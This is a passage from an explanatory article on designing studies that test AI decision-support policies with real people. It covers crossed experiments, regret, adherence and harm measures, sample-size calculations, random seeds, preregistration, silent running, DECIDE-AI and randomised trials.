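Technicians may have stopped following the advice because it often arrived late, or their own hesitation may have added to the software's delay. Making the software as reliable as the simulator would therefore gain 20 points if people used the policy, but only 8 if the policy acted alone.

The human model predicted a loss of 10 from people and an interaction of 4, so it missed half of the first and two thirds of the second. Real human models can be further off than that. Biswas and colleagues tested the same Overcooked agents with all three kinds of partner, which amounts to one row of such a table. In Counter Circuit, their four types of agent scored 60–120 with copies of themselves, 100–160 with a human model and 23–76 with people. The agent that did best with people had tied for last with the human model. (Such a comparison is only fair if every game lasts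 equally long.)

To measure regret, which none of the six scores does, the researchers need to test another policy in the bottom right-hand condition. Suppose they retrain the policy with realistic delays and a better human model, and it scores 70 with new technicians. The original policy's regret is then at least 10. If a policy retrained with only the delays scores 67, most of the recoverable loss came from leaving delays out of training, even though people caused more of the drop in score.

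The size of an interaction also depends on whether one adds the separate losses or multiplies the fractions of the score that remain. If the score falls from 100 to 92 with realistic software alone and to 80 with people alone, adding the losses gives an expected score of 72 with both, while multiplying the fractions gives 73.6. Multiplying makes the interaction 13.6 instead of 12. The difference hardly matters here, but the choice of method could make a small interaction vanish or change sign.

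A hospital can't let an untested policy treat patients by itself, so testers need a simulator or a task where mistakes do little harm to complete the full table.

### Comparison groups

To interpret a score of 60 with people, researchers need to know how people score without the policy. Suppose technicians using the realistic software score 55 alone, 60 with the policy and 63 with simple advice, such as "repair any machine in state 5 or worse". The policy raises their score by 5 points, which is 3 fewer than the simple rule does. Since the rule is itself a policy, the learned policy's regret is at least 3. The learned policy scored 92 without people, so on this task the plant would do better to carry out the policy's recommendations automatically, unless the technicians prevent rare disasters that don't show up in the average score.

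*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends giving every group the same screen, with the AI features switched off for the control group. Otherwise, a better display of the machine's condition could account for the 5-point difference. People in the control group may also open a chatbot on their phones, so researchers have to monitor which tools they use.

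*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) asks developers to publish scores for people alone, AI alone and both together. In the coding benchmark *CentaurEval* (2025), across three kinds of programming work, people alone solved 17–20% of the tasks, AI alone solved fewer than 4%, and people with AI solved 30–33%. A test of the AI alone would have missed how much it helped people. But the researchers designed the tasks to defeat AI working alone, so the results do not show how much it would help with everyday programming.

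### What to measure

The main measure is the return, which the researchers have to define before they see any data. That includes deciding how much each task counts, since a policy can improve some tasks and worsen others, as in the NASA simulator experiment.

Researchers estimate regret by comparing the policy with the best alternative they tried. If they tried several, the highest score is probably partly luck. Testing that alternative again on new people removes this bias.

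Researchers should measure adherence separately for each kind of state, and count only recommendations that differ from what the person would have done anyway. They can find out what the person would have done by asking for a decision before showing the advice. A random sample of decisions is enough, and asking every time would change the experiment, because people who have already committed to a decision may find bad advice easier to reject. Researchers should also record whether the same people reject advice repeatedly, since runs of rejections can change whether advice helps or harms.

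To measure harm from accepted bad advice, they compare each accepted recommendation $a_t$ with the action $b_t$ that the person would otherwise have taken in state $s_t$:

$$\text{harm} = \sum_{t\,\in\,\text{accepted}} \max\bigl(0,\; Q(s_t,b_t) - Q(s_t,a_t)\bigr)$$

Here $Q$ is the expected return after each action. In a simulator, researchers can estimate $Q$ by restarting from the same state many times with each action. A model of human behaviour should make the later decisions, because a perfect player might repair damage that a real technician would make worse. The same calculation for rejected recommendations, with the two actions swapped, gives the loss from ignoring good advice.

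The last measure is the share of decisions made in states unlike any in training. If a state is a list of numbers, the researchers can hold back some training episodes and calculate the distance from each state in them to the nearest state in the remaining episodes. They then set a threshold that only 1% of these distances exceed. If 15% of the states that technicians reach are beyond that threshold, the policy is often making decisions in unfamiliar states. If it then scores lower after unfamiliar states than after familiar ones, the unfamiliarity may be the cause, although those states may also be harder for any policy.

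### How many people, and how many runs each

People differ in skill, and the same person's score varies from run to run. Let $\sigma_p$ be the standard deviation between people, $\sigma_r$ the standard deviation between one person's runs, and $m$ the number of runs per person. To detect a true difference of $\Delta$ between two separate groups, each group needs about

$$n = \frac{16\,(\sigma_p^2 + \sigma_r^2/m)}{\Delta^2}$$

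people. This gives 80% power, which means that four out of five such studies would find the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The 16 is a rounded value of $2(1.96 + 0.84)^2 = 15.7$.

Suppose the standard deviation is 8 between people and 12 between runs, and the researchers want to detect the 5-point benefit of the maintenance aid:

| Runs per person | People per group | Runs per group |
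|---|---|---|
| 1 | 134 | 134 |
| 4 | 64 | 256 |
| 10 | 51 | 510 |
| Unlimited | 41 | – |

Having each person do four runs instead of one cuts the number of people needed by about half but nearly doubles the total number of runs. More runs can't completely replace more people, because they don't reduce the differences between people. The analysis also has to treat each person's runs as related. Treating 256 runs by 64 people as if they came from 256 different people would produce a "significant" difference between two equally good policies about 16% of the time instead of 5%.

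A significant result from a study that is too small also tends to overstate the true difference. With 20 people per group and one run each, researchers would detect a true difference of 5 only about 19% of the time, and the measured difference would have to be at least 8.9 to be significant. Anyone who used that figure to plan the next study would again recruit too few people.

*Principles and Guidelines* recommends a stricter significance threshold of 0.5% for new claims about the effects of AI, because early false positives could mislead a young field. This would raise the number of people needed per condition from 134 to 222 with one run each, and from 64 to 107 with four. It also warns that detecting an interaction takes about four times as many people as detecting an average effect. Showing that the aid helps beginners 5 points more than experts would take about 1,070 people in total,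 compared with 268 for its average benefit. The interaction in the crossed design takes fewer people to detect, because the researchers can run the policy alone thousands of times, so nearly all the uncertainty comes from the two conditions with real people. Detecting an interaction of 12 points takes about 24 people in each of those conditions.

### Random seeds

A random seed is a number that determines a simulator's "random" events, such as which machine fails and when an order is late. If everyone in the group using the policy gets an easy seed, the policy may look better than it is. Researchers should use many seeds and give every group the same set. No one should get the same seed twice, because people may remember which machine broke.

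Seeds also affect training, so the same algorithm can produce a better or worse policy each time it is run with a different seed. This does not matter if the plant only wants to know whether one frozen policy works. To show that one training method beats another, however, researchers need several policies from each. If policies from the same method vary in performance with a standard deviation of 6, testing only one per method adds a standard error of about 8.5 to the comparison, however many people take part.

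### Learning and order effects

The formula assumes that a person's runs vary around a constant average, but people learn between runs. The average over four runs therefore describes someone with a little more experience than the beginner measured in a single run. The researchers should decide in advance which level of experience they want to measure, and report the score for each run. If the aid is for daily use, they can give everyone practice first and measure only the later runs.

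If each person uses both policies, differences in skill cancel out, so the test needs fewer people. In the example above, 24 people who each did four runs with both policies would be enough, instead of 128 in two separate groups. This works only if the difference between the policies is about the same for everyone and using the first policy does not affect how people use the second.

Suppose new technicians score 70 with policy A and 60 with policy B. Policy A teaches a useful habit, so technicians who use A first then score 68 with B. Those who use B first then score 70 with A. Even with half the people assigned to each order, the averages are 70 for A and 64 for B, which understates the 10-point difference for new users. Comparing only the scores from each person's first policy corrects this, but requires the larger sample again. Separate groups are therefore safer when an aid is likely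 to teach people something.

### Preregistration, logs and updates

Before collecting data, researchers should publish their main measure, sample size, planned comparisons and reasons for excluding participants. Exclusions matter especially in tests of advice, because someone who ignores the aid or tries to break it may look like a careless participant. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends reporting the results with and without exclusions. It also recommends keeping people in their assigned group for the main analysis even if they did not use the aid. Dropping technicians who ignored it would remove one of the losses the study is meant to measure.

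The log should contain every recommendation, including rejected ones, with the state, the person's action, the policy version, and the times when the software issued and displayed the advice. Suppose one recommendation in five arrives after the technician has already acted, and technicians follow 80% of those they see in time. If late recommendations are logged as rejections, measured adherence is 64%, and engineers might try to make the advice more persuasive when they need to make the software faster. Asking for a brief reason after some rejections also helps distinguish a technician who distrusts the aid from one who can hear that the bearing has already failed.

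Session logs let others check how participants worked, but they can't make up for a weak study design. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), five people reproduced the computations from 20 research papers, with and without an AI agent, and the researchers published terminal logs of both kinds of session. The estimated benefit of the agent was statistically significant, but the study was too small to show whether the benefit differed between fields. The participants were also co-authors who knew when they had the agent's help.

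If developers update the policy halfway through a study, they can't tell whether later results improved because the policy got better or because users had practised. They can avoid this by keeping the same version until the study ends. If they have to correct a dangerous fault, they can keep assigning new people to both groups and compare the groups separately before and after the update. People who learned to work with the old version may keep habits they formed with it, so new participants give a cleaner test of the new version.

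### From silent running to a controlled trial

Before anyone relies on the aid, developers can reject weak policies with little effort. Abdelwahed, Hanna and Taylor (2024), in *Conservative Evaluation of Offline Policy Learning*, propose deploying a policy only when a lower bound on its off-policy estimate exceeds the existing controller's performance. Developers can also use an adherence-robustness analysis to check whether the gain would disappear if people followed only some of the aid's advice.

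The next step is silent running, also called shadow mode, in which the policy receives live data but nobody sees its recommendations. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* recommends using this stage to measure delays, missing data, differences from the training population, and how often the system receives data from patients it was not built for. These measurements can also help make the software in the crossed experiment realistic, so it makes sense to start silent running before that experiment. In *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, a hospital service hid the AI's output from radiologists and used the results to configure the system and prepare its safety documents.

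Silent running can't show whether people will follow the advice. *High Time for Pathology AI* adds that silent running can't directly establish savings in workload or reporting time. When a sequential policy runs silently, few patients reach the states that its advice would lead to, just as in a log of unaided work.

Tikhomirov, Semmler and colleagues (2026) screened 891 articles and included 75 in *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence*. Most of the 75 reported technical measures such as accuracy, and relatively few discussed how people would interact with the system. The review found no formal guidelines for silent trials. According to the eye-care magazine mivision, a group called Project CANAIRI is now writing some.

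After silent running, a few people use the aid for real decisions under close supervision. Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues (2022), in *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems*, provide DECIDE-AI, a 27-item checklist for this stage that 151 experts helped develop. Several items match the measures above: how much people used the system, when and why they disagreed with it, what errors and harm occurred, and how users' performance changed with experience. Doctors count as participants in the study along with patients, since a doctor's experience can change how well the system works.

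DECIDE-AI makes a comparison group optional, because early studies are usually too small to show that a system works and have other aims, such as finding hazards. Its experts disagreed about changing the system during a study, but the published guidance accepts changes at this stage if researchers make them safely and report when and why, so that a fixed version can go into the later trial.

Leonard-Hawkhead, Higgins and colleagues (2025), in *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?*, checked 19 studies against the DECIDE-AI checklist. On average, the studies reported 85% of the general items but only 30% of those specific to AI, and none cited the checklist. These gaps are partly excusable, because nine of the studies appeared before the checklist did, and several seem to test an algorithm's accuracy with no doctor using its advice.

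The last step before wide use is a randomised trial that compares people with the aid to people without it. The SPIRIT-AI guideline covers the trial's plan, and the CONSORT-AI guideline covers its report. The researchers must decide whether to randomise patients or doctors. If each doctor uses the aid for half of their patients, they may apply what they learn from it to the other half, which hides some of the benefit. Assigning each doctor to one group avoids this but needs more patients, since patients of the same doctor tend to have similar results. With 20 patients per doctor and a correlation of 0.05 between their results, the trial needs 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95 times as many patients.

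Monitoring continues after the trial because both the patients and the doctors' habits can change. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found little direct evidence of how organisations monitor, adapt and retire such systems in practice.

### Should AI evaluation include people?

Most AI benchmarks test a system by itself. In *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) argue that this steers developers towards replacing people and away from skills that matter in joint work, such as asking questions and admitting uncertainty. They want researchers to evaluate people and AI together, using three tiers. Cheap tests of the AI alone screen for basic ability, simulated people help developers improve the design, and real participants test systems close to deployment.

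The claim that benchmarks push the economy towards replacing workers is hard to test. There is good evidence for the narrower claim that scores from tests without people are a poor guide to results with people, and the medical advice experiment is a clear example.

Cost is the most obvious objection to testing with people. Kulveit and colleagues answer that researchers can share testing platforms, recruit participants online and reserve large studies for promising systems. How much this helps depends on who the users are. One-hour sessions for 128 people cost £1,280 at £10 an hour, but £12,800 with specialists at £100 an hour, and the developers may have to pay again after the next revision. Simulated people are cheaper, but Kulveit and colleagues accept that simulations probably understate fatigue, emotion and the variety of real users, and so should not replace the final test.

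Results with people are also harder to repeat. A benchmark with fixed questions gives nearly the same score each time, but human participants differ in skill and motivation. If the true difference between groups is 5, exact repetitions of a study with 64 people per group and four runs each would mostly find differences between 1.5 and 8.5. Kulveit and colleagues recommend larger samples, standard procedures and having the same people try several systems. They also want researchers to measure participants' skill at working with AI, since two studies could disagree simply because one recruited more experienced users.

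*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes trying out a protocol with volunteers. It concludes that formal hypothesis tests make little sense for studies this small, and that detailed descriptions of how AI changes people's behaviour are more useful. Such descriptions are good for discovering why technicians reject advice, but not for choosing between two policies 5 points apart, because an observer can't see that difference when one person's score varies by 12 points from run to run.

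The hardest objection is that models change faster than researchers can test them with people. A developer may withdraw a chatbot's model before a year-long trial of it ends. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, interviewed 16 people who had run human-AI studies and describe several partial solutions, including standard sets of tasks and testing systems that track versions. *Principles and Guidelines* also recommends keeping the model version fixed but acknowledges that the basic problem remains.

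A frozen policy for maintenance or drug doses has less of this problem, because its owner decides when to replace it. Some of the work, such as measured software delays and records of what people do unaided, also carries over to the next version. Adherence is less likely to carry over, because technicians who have learned to ignore one aid may ignore a better successor. A major update therefore needs at least a small new study with people.
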